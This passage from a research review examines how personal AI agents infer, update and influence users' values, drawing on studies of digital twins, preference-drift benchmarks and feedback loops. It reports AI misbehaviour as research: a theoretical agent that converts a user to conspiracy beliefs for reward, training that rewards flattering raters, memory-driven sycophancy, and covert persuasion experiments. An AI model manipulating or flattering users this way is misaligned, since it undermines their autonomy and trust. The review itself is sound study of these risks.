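Twins given the 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given only demographics, although their answers correlated better with people's real ones. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Each answer is one point off in both cases, but the full twins put the two people in the right order. That may be useful to a researcher comparing groups, but a personal agent has only one user, so it needs to get the actual answer right.

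In 154 of 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. The full twins' answers were also closer to those of the demographic twins than to those of the people they represented. They were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none made a large difference.

The two studies measure accuracy differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. Park and colleagues included questions about politics, religion and family, which an interview about someone's life would cover, although they removed questions that overlapped too closely. Peng and colleagues chose new and varied situations. An agent can probably predict its user's general attitudes fairly well after a long interview, but there is much less evidence that it can predict what the user would want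 in an unfamiliar situation.

*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) found that simulations reproduced the spread of answers in a group better than they reproduced individuals' answers. Information about the person helped with individual answers too, but not enough for the simulations to replace that person.

What users write unprompted may be less informative than their answers to questions. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as those people. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without any text, and adding more posts did not steadily reduce their errors. They did best on people near the middle of each trait and often gave answers too close to average for people at the extremes.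 All four models, including GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones might get more from the same posts.

The largest gains in these studies came from asking people about themselves at length. Park and colleagues' interviews, like the 500 questions, are more like an alignment dialogue than an agent reading its user's messages. Most of the evidence also concerns opinions and personality, and values may be easier or harder to predict.

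Future tests could focus on people whom a generic profile does not fit. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) started with the questionnaire answers of 959 Americans, many of whom had similar values, and selected the 152 profiles that differed most from one another. An agent that treated everyone as average would be less likely to do well on such a set.

### Whether an agent acts on the profile it has

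An accurate profile is of little use if the agent does not follow it. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) steered assistants towards one value from an opposing pair, either self-direction and security or universalism and power. A second model played a user who pushed for the same value or the opposite one. After each of the ten turns, they estimated which of the two values the assistant was expressing more strongly, using a probe, a small program trained to recognise values in a model's internal activity.

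Without steering, all three assistants tended to favour self-direction over security and universalism over power. When only the simulated user pushed for a value, the assistant usually moved towards it. When the assistant's instructions and the user pushed for opposing values, the value the model already favoured prevailed in 39 of 48 combinations of model, steering method and values. It made little difference whether the instructions or the user supported that value.

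Suppose a man tells his agent to put security first when it advises him about his savings, then later argues for a risky investment because he wants to be his own boss. An agent that behaved like these models would probably drift towards his argument, even though he gave the instruction for just such moments. If he had instead asked it to encourage his independence and then argued for caution, it would have been more likely to follow the instruction.

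Steering also wore off as conversations went on, which a test of single replies would have missed. One assistant had instructions to favour self-direction while the user pressed for security. On a scale where zero means the two values are balanced, it scored 2.10 in the first turn but only 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn onwards. Another had instructions to favour power, which its user also wanted. It moved towards power for three or four turns, then drifted back and was favouring universalism by the seventh.

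Reminding the assistant of its instructions whenever it drifted did not reliably correct the drift. Directly changing the model's internal activity made the steering last longer, but steering in some directions also made the assistant repeat itself endlessly. In one set of conversations, the coherence of its replies fell from about 93 to 28.5 out of 100.

The experiment used simulated users and open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than today's leading assistants. Liscio and colleagues also did not check the probe's readings against human judgement. The results therefore can't show how often commercial assistants abandon a user's profile, but they resemble the bias in the chat study, where a different model overestimated how much people valued self-direction. So someone who cares more about security or tradition could be at a disadvantage both when the agent writes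 the profile and when it gives advice.

### Types of misreading

A common mistake is to read too much into a passing remark. In the chat study, a participant mentioned a good, cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch. The model took this as evidence that wealth was unimportant to him and rated its importance 2, though he had rated it 5. Agents that infer values from conversation are most prone to this error, because people talk to them about whatever is on their minds. Another participant pointed out that an agent that hears mostly about someone's job will base its whole impression of them on that job. Interviews that cover many parts of life reduce the risk.

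An agent stereotypes when it fills gaps in its knowledge of a user with what is typical of similar people. Peng and colleagues' twins did this even with 500 answers to draw on. Deployed systems do it too. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (Motnikar, Baum and colleagues, 2025) studied a European employment service's career-advice chatbot, which offered a range of careers but subtly reinforced gender stereotypes in its recommendations. The risk is greatest for agents that store little about their users, since they have little else to go on. Predicting norms from similar users carries a related risk for people with unusual combinations of views.

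An agent can also identify a value correctly but get its strength wrong. One participant enjoyed provoking the chatbot to see how it would react, and the model rated his desire for power over others a 5. He had rated it a 2 and described himself as merely "curious about the strings". The model's stated confidence did not reliably indicate when it was wrong. It was 95% confident that avoiding shame was very important to a woman who had rated it only a 3. She had described herself as embarrassed to exist, but said she didn't much care what other people thought of her.

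These errors came from inference, but they can do the most damage in an explicit model that calculates with numbers. In such a model, one wrong weight can reverse a norm, as in the sunglasses example. A model that only ranks values is less sensitive to these errors, as long as the order is right.

Missing context causes a different error, in which the agent assumes that a user doesn't care about something they haven't mentioned. The man who cared about his country's security had never discussed it with the bot. Another participant, who had talked about meditation, gave caring for nature a 6 and was surprised that the model gave it a 2. Agents that learn only from behaviour are most likely to make this error. For example, a fitness watch collects no evidence about friendship, and a record of someone's Tuesday evenings is little evidence of what they would do for a sick parent.

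Asking reduces this risk because the agent can raise subjects that have not come up, but the wording of a question can introduce errors. One participant hesitated to say she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she thought it might make her sound like a Republican. In *Value Faces* (2026), a model rates the values people express in their conversations and marks a value as "no data" when a conversation contains no evidence about it. A personal agent that infers values could do the same and ask only about the values it has no evidence for.

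## Keeping the model current as the person changes

Even an accurate user model goes out of date. Suppose the woman with the Tuesday reminders has been swimming most weeks since spring and then misses three sessions in a row. The agent has to decide whether she has had a bad month or has given up swimming.

### A lapse or a change of mind

The agent can estimate how likely each explanation is. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Suppose it starts with a 5% chance that she has given up the goal. If she still holds it, she misses a session 30% of the time, for ordinary reasons such as a late meeting. If she has given it up, she misses 95% of sessions and goes only when a friend invites her. After one missed session, Bayes' rule puts the chance that she has given up at

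(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.14.

Each further miss multiplies the odds that she has given up by 0.95 / 0.3, or about 3.2, so the chance rises to 35% after two misses and 63% after three. If she then goes swimming once, it falls to 11%. A visit changes the estimate more than an absence does, because people who have given up rarely go.

Suppose she was away on a work trip for those three weeks. She would have missed every session whatever she wanted, so the absences are not evidence and the chance should still be 5%. The agent got 63% because it counted one cause as three separate pieces of evidence.

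Designers can't list every possible cause, but they can allow for unknown ones. If the agent assumes a 10% chance that something it doesn't know about kept her away for all three weeks, the probability of three misses is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.12 if she still has the goal and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.87 if she has given it up. The chance that she has given it up is then 27% instead of 63%.

The agent's choice should also depend on how harmful a mistake would be. Suppose dropping a goal she still holds does her 10 units of harm, continuing to remind her of a goal she has abandoned does 4, and making her answer a question does 1. The table shows the expected harm of each action, leaving aside unknown causes.

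| Misses in a row | Chance she has given up | Keep reminding | Stop reminding | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 35% | 1.4 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1 |
| 4 | 84% | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 5 | 94% | 3.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The agent should say nothing after one miss and ask after two, three or four. By the fifth, it is confident enough to stop without asking, although it would be polite to send her a short message saying it has stopped. If a question burdened her by more than about 2.9 units, asking would never be worthwhile. The calculation assumes that she answers truthfully.

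### How often events change what people want

The 5% in the example needs a source, but there is little data on how often people's everyday preferences change. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and rated, on a seven-point scale, six preferences it might affect. Two weeks later they rated the same preferences again.

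The researchers counted an event as changing a person's preferences if two to five of the six ratings shifted by at least three points. Of the 470 events that took place and had complete ratings, 17.5% did so. The share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 46% at two points and 70% at one point.

Some of these shifts may have been unrelated to the event, since people's answers vary from week to week. The estimate leaves out cases where participants cancelled or delayed their plans, and those cases could have shown how much ratings move without an event. The sample was also unusual, as 87% of participants worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40. Still, the figures suggest an agent should not rewrite its user model every time something happens in the user's life.

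### Changes the user never mentions

Li and colleagues used these estimates to build HorizonBench, a test with 360 simulated users. Each user has six months of conversations with an assistant, about 4,300 messages on average. Every life event has a 15% chance of changing two to five related preferences. The user mentions the event without saying what has changed, but later conversations may reflect the new preferences.

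In September, after a break-up, one simulated user likes the assistant to comfort her with stories. By late November, after a fire at the restaurant she runs and a national heritage award, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate in December, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model has to choose between five replies that would all suit the occasion. The correct one gives her three steps for the next day, while another tells an inspiring story, as she would have wanted in September. When a preference has changed and the history contains its earlier version, one of the wrong answers always matches that version, so researchers can see when a model is relying on outdated information.

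Li and colleagues gave the full histories to 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the 4,245 questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores this low were possible because the researchers had kept only questions that five models got wrong without the history, which removed those with an obvious answer.

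All 25 models scored lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average difference was small (25.1% versus 27.9%). When they were wrong, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. Most of this excess came from questions generated by OpenAI's o3, where the share was 38.2%. On questions from the two other generators, it was 25.7% and 24.6%, close to chance. The low scores therefore mostly reflect how hard it is to find any preference in such a long history.

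A smaller test of two newer models gives better evidence of a specific problem with updating. It used 200 questions about changed preferences and varied what the models could read.

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
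| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing everything irrelevant from the history did not help, so its length was not the main obstacle here. One sentence from the user about the change raised accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points, while an irrelevant sentence in the same place made no clear difference. Li and colleagues conclude that remembering what a user said and knowing what the user wants now are separate abilities.

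But GPT-6 Astra was still wrong about half the time when the user had stated the change outright, so it must have had other difficulties too. Some questions may also have debatable answers. In a check of 60 questions, three people saw the earlier preference and the conversation about the event, then chose the new preference from five options. A majority chose the intended answer on 87% of the questions, and all three did on 70%.

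Claude Opus 4.5 did worse on changed preferences when it received only part of the history. Li and colleagues tried keyword search, two kinds of search by meaning, and taking the ten most recent messages. The model's score fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40.3% and 42.8%. Keyword search found the conversation about the life event in only 18.5% of cases, slightly less often than random selection would have. This makes sense, because a message about a fire has few words in common with a request for encouragement. Mem0, a widely used memory system that extracts facts as conversations arrive, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1, compared with 19.3% for the same model with the full history.

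### Interests that expire

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from real behaviour instead of invented life events. The benchmark draws on more than a million timestamped social media actions over 30 days, including likes, saves and skipped posts. However, each of its 200 users is a composite. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools about ten people with similar interests and samples a new history from the pool. GPT-5.5 then added personas, messages and chatbot conversations. If an interest fades in one of these histories, a person may have lost interest, or the later samples may have come from someone else.

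Jiang and colleagues tracked 1,554 sustained interests. People kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded, 8% were new and growing, and 1% appeared in a short burst. These figures probably understate how common passing interests are, because the analysis covered only sustained ones. A month of data is also too little to show that an interest will last.

One task tests whether a model stops using a preference that has expired, such as an interest in cruises after the trip is over. The model answers in free text and a language model grades the answer, so there is no chance baseline. GPT-5.5 did best with a written profile that it revised as it read the history, scoring about 80%, though it still relied on the outdated preference in 25.7% of answers. It scored 73.1% with the full history and only 56.9% with Mem0, where it relied on the outdated preference in 51.4% of answers. Agents that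 searched the history themselves, including Claude Opus 4.8, could find the evidence but often treated outdated preferences as current. They scored around 65% and used outdated preferences in 37% to 40% of answers.

The order of the methods changed in a second task, ranking social media posts before and after a short-term interest ended. GPT-5.5 scored 57.7 out of 100 with Mem0 and 46.2 with its written profile. The best score, 60.3, came from a version of GPT-5.5 that could search the files. A memory method that works well for conversation may do poorly at recommendations.

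### Broken legs and former favourites

HorizonBench compares its benchmark with two others from 2026 that test outdated memories in different ways. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where new information makes an old memory invalid without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions breaking a leg. The model then has to answer a direct question about whether the user still cycles to work, respond to a request for a bike maintenance plan that assumes the user still rides every day, and help plan this week's commute. The best model got 55.2% right across 400 such scenarios. Models often accepted the false assumption in the second kind of request.

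A broken leg, like the closed running route in Wolff and colleagues' example, stops someone from exercising but does not change whether they want to. The three requests do not test whether a model would suggest cycling after the leg has healed, so a system that deleted the preference could do well on them.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, test much more frequent changes. In their three-month histories, each of ten simulated professionals adds, changes or withdraws information about 1,170 times, and 37% of these operations are updates or deletions. Their score rewards a model for using current information and penalises it for using outdated information:

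score = share of current facts used − λ × share of outdated facts used,

with a minimum of zero. Here λ is the number of outdated facts to avoid divided by the total number of facts the grader checks. Suppose a film recommendation should reflect three current tastes and avoid one director the user has grown tired of. A model that uses all four facts scores 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.75. Ordinary accuracy would give it full marks, but even 0.75 seems generous if the recommended film is by that director.

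Six memory systems improved results only marginally on this benchmark. They all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so systems built on current models may do better.

### What simulated users cannot show

Simulations record exactly when and why each preference changed, which real conversations don't. But the designers decide how the simulated people change. In *EvoArena* (2026), preferences go through chains of one to five updates, caused for example by new routines or constraints. In *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), each user has 99 sessions over four months, with five scripted changes of preference. Such tests can show whether an agent follows the changes its designers imagined, but not whether real people would change that way, for example whether a restaurant owner would come to prefer action plans after a fire.

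A simulated user has a definite current preference, whereas a real one may be undecided or want different things on different days. In HorizonBench, 59% of the questions concern preferences that have changed. A system tuned to do well on this test might be too quick to revise its user model in ordinary life, where people's preferences mostly stay the same from month to month.

None of these scores measures whether an agent can tell a lapse from a change of mind. Testing this would require users who sincerely want to do something and often fail. Simulated users also don't get tired of questions or uninstall an agent that nags them, so measuring how much the questions bother users requires studies with people.

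An agent that remembers feedback correctly can still misjudge what the user wants now. In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Kaur, Dammu and colleagues (2025) simulated customers who returned to an online shop for a second visit. The shopping agent successfully used what it had learned on the first visit, but those preferences sometimes no longer matched what the customer wanted, and its suggestions became too rigid.

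### Ways of updating the record

The simplest method is to overwrite the old entry. In PersonaMem-v3, GPT-5.5 kept a written profile in which it could add, edit, merge or remove lines, and this profile gave the best result on expired preferences. But repeated rewriting loses information. Each update dropped or rephrased about 14% of the lines, and with the standard size limit, 83% of the facts survived to the end in some form. Overwriting also leaves no record of the change. If the agent replaces "swims on Tuesdays" with "does yoga", it cannot later suggest that the user go back to swimming.

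Forgetting on request is a related problem. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for requests to discard sensitive information or outdated habits. The benchmark has to check both what the agent forgets and what it still remembers, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by deleting everything.

An agent can instead keep old entries with their dates and trust them less as they age. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, give a general formula for this, which in words is

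new belief ∝ fit with the latest observation × old belief, adjusted for possible change since then.

The adjustment makes the agent's confidence in an entry decay over time. If the woman has a 2% chance of giving up swimming in any week and the agent gets no new evidence about it for 26 weeks, its confidence that she still wants to swim should fall from 95% to 0.95 × 0.98²⁶ ≈ 56%. The rate of decay should differ between entries, since an interest in hotels in Rome may last two weeks and a concern for health may last decades. None of the benchmarks described here tests particular rates.

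Dates alone are not enough, because they don't show whether what the user said is still true. Li and colleagues repeated their test with preferences expressed within two weeks of the question. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated answer 47.7% of the time. Mem0 also stores dated facts, but it still relied heavily on expired preferences in PersonaMem-v3.

Jiang and colleagues used a points system in building their benchmark to separate lasting preferences from short-term aims. An explicit action, such as a like, counted for one point, and an implicit one, such as watching most of a video, counted for half a point. A lasting preference needed 20 points from explicit evidence or 50 from implicit evidence, while a short-term aim needed only 3. They chose these thresholds to suit their data and did not test them as rules for an agent. The thresholds would not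 work well for weekly activities, since someone who swam every Tuesday would need 20 weeks to show a lasting preference. For many short-term aims, the agent could just ask the user for an end date.

Other methods record why an entry changed or when it applies. *TransMem* (2026) stores each change as a separate record that links the new preference to the old one, so the agent can retrieve the change itself. Lu and colleagues give every entry four fields: a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it covers, and whether it is active, replaced or withdrawn. A request for oat milk in one delivery would then not affect later orders.

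Lu and colleagues tested how much these fields contribute. With one of two models, their system correctly answered 53.7% of questions on an earlier version of PersonaMem. The next best memory system scored 48.9%, and the model scored 56.9% when given the full history. But the fields added only 1.3 points over plain sentences, and 1.9 points with the other model. In a separate test of tasks such as ordering food, the system succeeded in all four attempts slightly more often with plain sentences than with the fields. Most of the benefit came from training the system to write a fresh set of notes for each request. When it wrote the notes without the request, accuracy fell to about 40%.

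Linking preferences to each other or to values would let an agent work out what else a change affects. Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a prototype they present as a first baseline, which searches for related memories whenever new information arrives. If a user breaks a leg, for example, it also checks whether its record that they cycle to work still holds. The explicit models that connect norms to values already contain such links, but researchers have not yet tested whether the links keep a user model accurate for longer.

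The last option is to review the model with the user at set times, which alignment dialogues allow. The HorizonBench experiment that added one sentence indirectly supports this, because a user could supply such a sentence in answer to a question. But the experiment was a simulation and does not show how often people would tolerate being asked.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that agents track users' current behaviour rather than rely on what they said at the start. They also advise designers to put consistency before accuracy, because people can get used to predictable errors but not to random ones. An agent that revised its model after every missed session might be more accurate on average but harder to get used to. A monthly review, with an extra question after a major event such as a move or illness, seems a reasonable compromise.

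### Why long studies with real people are scarce

Testing any of these methods properly would mean following people for months while they used an agent. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term Measurements* why researchers seldom do this. Participants have to keep using the system on a schedule, and many drop out. Participants also know that researchers are recording their conversations, so they may behave differently from people who use an assistant for their own purposes. Long recordings of these conversations raise privacy concerns, and the people willing to take part may not be typical.

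The controlled studies they describe lasted three to 12 weeks and mostly examined how chatbots affect people, for instance their loneliness, sense of intimacy or dependence on the chatbot. They did not check whether a stored user model stayed accurate. Li and colleagues' 13-week study did measure changing preferences, but its participants filled in surveys and did not use an agent, so it could not test whether an agent would keep up with those changes.

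Mitchell and colleagues call for measures of how people change as they interact with a model, datasets that pair long-term conversations with those measures, and training methods that reduce harm that appears only over time. They suggest using established questionnaires, including those for values and well-being, at intervals during a study. A language model could also estimate the scores from what people write, but they warn that such estimates are weak approximations unless researchers validate them carefully.

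Data from studies of chatbots' long-term effects on users could also show whether an agent's model of a user keeps up as the person changes. Researchers could ask participants about their priorities every few weeks and compare the answers with what the agent had stored. They would need to ask some questions twice within a few days to separate real changes from ordinary inconsistency. A comparison group without an agent would also help, since the agent may have caused some of the changes.

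## Whether the agent alters or freezes the values it models

An agent that keeps its user model up to date may be recording changes that it caused. Suppose the woman who wants to swim misses a few sessions, and her agent concludes that she prefers television. It drops the reminder and suggests a new series every Tuesday. She watches it, partly because it is there and nothing has reminded her of the pool, and the agent counts each evening as further evidence that she prefers television. This is a feedback loop in which the agent's actions shape what she does, and perhaps what she wants, and her behaviour then seems to confirm the user model.

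The loop can alter her values or freeze them. If she still wanted to swim when the suggestions began, the agent may have talked her out of it. If she was growing tired of television, the agent may have kept her watching for longer. The user model could end up accurate in both cases, so comparing it with her current answers cannot detect the problem.

### Which version of the user to serve

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an agent should aim for when its actions can change what the user wants. Most methods assume a single, fixed reward function, but Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the user's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the agent's actions change that state.

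In their main example, an agent can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them, but seeing one makes him a believer who wants more. He rates the first one at −100 and each later one at +100. Doing nothing scores zero, and three theories in a row score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. An agent that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he rates it at each moment, will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

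Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because the converted Bob approves of his own conversion and his earlier objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so training can reward a model for winning them over by flattering them or hiding information.

Serving Bob's initial preferences looks safer, because the agent gains nothing by changing his preferences later. This works if Bob starts out as a sceptic. But if he already believed conspiracy theories when the agent learned his preferences, it would keep showing them to him and would draw him back if he began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because once Bob is locked in, he will say he wants things to stay as they are.

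An agent that serves people's initial preferences can even lead them away from those preferences. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life. The agent urges him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he rates every further step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find a weakness in each.

| What the agent maximises | Main weakness |
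|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | Rewards turning users into people who are easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction as the final self judges it | Ignores the objections of earlier selves |
| Satisfaction as the initial self judges it | Can lock users in or make them miserable |
| Satisfaction by the preferences users would have had without the agent | Cannot help them develop further than they would have alone |
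| Satisfaction at each moment, without changing how preferences develop | Often leaves the agent nothing to do |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Overlooks later costs and makes the agent less capable |
| Satisfaction by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Only improvements that every version of the user accepts | The versions may agree on nothing |

Planning less far ahead removes some kinds of influence but does not solve the problem. An agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob for the sake of later rewards, but it may offer clickbait, which pleases users now and loses their trust later. An agent that plans further ahead can take that loss of trust into account, but it also has time to benefit from changing its users.

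Under the last aim in the table, which is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, the agent may influence its user only if every version of the user that could result would judge the outcome at least as good as having no agent. The swimmer and the television lover might both welcome a reminder about a dentist's appointment, so the agent could send it. They would disagree about Tuesday evenings, so the agent might have to say nothing about them. Designers must therefore choose between an agent that often does nothing and one that relies on somebody's judgement about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help each other without having settled this question.

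The paper also points out that the mathematics cannot distinguish good influence from bad. Bob's numbers could equally describe a man who hates running until he becomes a runner. The examples are small and invented, and they assume that the agent knows exactly how its actions change people. They prove that each aim can fail but do not show how often it would.

### An outdated model as an anchor

Tomašev and colleagues use equations to study the loop in which the user and the agent's model of the user change together. The model moves towards the user's current values at a certain learning rate. The user also moves towards the model, because an agent that acts on the user's old values keeps presenting the world in terms of them.

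A toy calculation with invented numbers shows what this can do. Suppose the woman has recently begun to put friends before work, but her agent still has work first and fills her free evenings with tasks. Let 1 stand for her new view and 0 for the old one. Her value v starts at 1 and the agent's model m at 0. In each period, v closes a share a of the gap between them, and m closes a share b:

change in v = a × (m − v); change in m = b × (v − m).

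The sum b·v + a·m stays the same throughout, because the two changes cancel out. Once v and m have met, both must therefore equal

(b·v0 + a·m0) / (a + b),

where v0 and m0 are the starting values. The table shows where they settle if a = 0.02.

| Agent's learning rate (b) | Both settle at |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.20 |

She keeps about nine-tenths of her change of mind if the agent learns fast, but only half if it learns at the same rate as it influences her. The final user model is perfectly accurate in every row. If she corrected the model on the first day, she would lose nothing, because m would then start at 1.

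Nothing in the toy calculation pulls her back towards her new view. Tomašev and colleagues add such a force, which they call the environment and which represents the values that would serve the person best in current conditions. It changes over time, and people adapt to it at their own rate. Their simulations also include the influence of other people and some random exploration. For a single user in a steadily changing environment, they derive how far the user falls behind:

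lag = (influence + learning rate) / (learning rate × adaptation rate).

With the paper's default settings (0.1 for influence, 0.1 for the learning rate and 0.05 for adaptation), the lag is 40 simulation steps, compared with 20 for someone no assistant influences. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24 steps, and lowering the rate to 0.02 increases the lag to 120.

Tomašev and colleagues therefore claim that fast learning can partly prevent value lock-in. Some lock-in would remain, because even a model that copied the user's values at every step would leave a lag of 22. They also warn that rapid adjustment may make the system swing back and forth. A personal agent that learned fast would be more likely to mistake a bad fortnight for a lasting change in the user's values.

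The simulations also included sudden changes in the environment. Recovery took much longer when influence was above 0.25 and the learning rate was below 0.1. In one run of 150 steps, a strongly influenced population stayed badly adapted after the change, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as a trap. "Lock-in" may be too strong a word, because in the equations for a single user, anyone who adapts to the environment at all eventually recovers. With that run's influence of 0.5 and default values for the other settings, the remaining gap halves about every 89 steps, compared with every 14 without an assistant, so a run of 150 steps would end well before recovery was complete. A step does not correspond to any number of days, so these figures can't be used to estimate the delay for a real person.

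In the model, people keep using an assistant as long as it matches their values, even if those values no longer suit their circumstances. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap. Flattery makes the trap harder to escape, because users don't notice that the assistant's picture of them is out of date.

The conclusion that less influence is always better follows partly from how the model works. The assistant can only pull people towards their past, and never tells them anything new. The model also treats every change in the environment as one that people should follow. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful and that attachment to older values may then protect people. A man drifting into gambling might be glad of an agent that remembers what he wanted last year.

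One proposal is an adaptive assistant that reduces its influence when the user is out of step with the environment. In a simulation, this worked well only if the assistant also learned faster. Otherwise its model stayed at the old values, and the assistant later pulled the user back towards them. A real agent could not directly measure which values suit its user's circumstances, so it would need a substitute measure.

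### How much assistants change people's opinions

The effect of this depends on how strongly an assistant influences its user, and no study described here measures an assistant's influence on a person's values. The closest evidence concerns political opinions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the same ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

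Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point (0.034 standard deviations), while the openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points (0.36 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into one.

This is good evidence that a few slanted remarks will not gradually transform people's views. It is less reassuring about personal agents, because their users often start the important conversations themselves. When the woman asks whether she should take the job in Lisbon, she invites the kind of open discussion that had the larger effect. A personal agent can also influence her by deciding which reminders to send and which evenings to fill. The experiment did not test that kind of influence, and an opinion about one economic policy may change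 more or less easily than a value.

AI can be very effective at persuading people openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and others in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than the experts, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Their advantage came mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

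In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate change in opinion remained a month after a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o. But people rarely have such conversations by chance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not shown up in the real world, although any political campaign could use it. That argument applies better to campaigns, which leave public traces, than to small changes in one person's behavior.

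A user's trust is poor evidence that an agent's influence is good, because people may not notice when an assistant misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

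### Agreement caused by memory

An assistant can also freeze someone's views by agreeing with them. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, who each sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages. They had five models give personal advice with and without this history, and measured how often the advice was too agreeable or flattering.

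A memory profile, a short summary of the user drawn from the conversations, was associated with increases in agreeableness of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given the conversations themselves, but the profile had no significant effect on it. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Some of the effect was unrelated to the user, since two models also became more agreeable after unrelated, artificial conversations.

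Jain and colleagues also asked participants how well political explanations from two of the models reflected their views. Explanations moved towards a participant's views only when the model had correctly inferred them, and the shift was about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. An accurate user model can therefore make it easier for an assistant to tell people what they already think.

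Agreement is often appropriate, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted it as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or qualification. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before each message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the increase depended on the profile matching the user.

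Every model became more agreeable when given the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. A long conversation with an invented user raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points even without a profile, but one about science and coding slightly reduced it.

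These studies show that memory can change what an assistant says, but they did not track whether the extra agreement made users' views more rigid over time. The models tested are older than today's best, and the effect varied widely between them, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

### Conversations in which users hand over judgement

Some users ask an assistant to decide what they should value. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for three risks: that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user would delegate moral judgements to the assistant, and that the user would hand over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

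Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. All three risks were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of these conversations, the assistant called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and said what the user should do, without asking what mattered to the user. In others, users repeatedly asked for romantic messages and seemed to send them word for word, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges.

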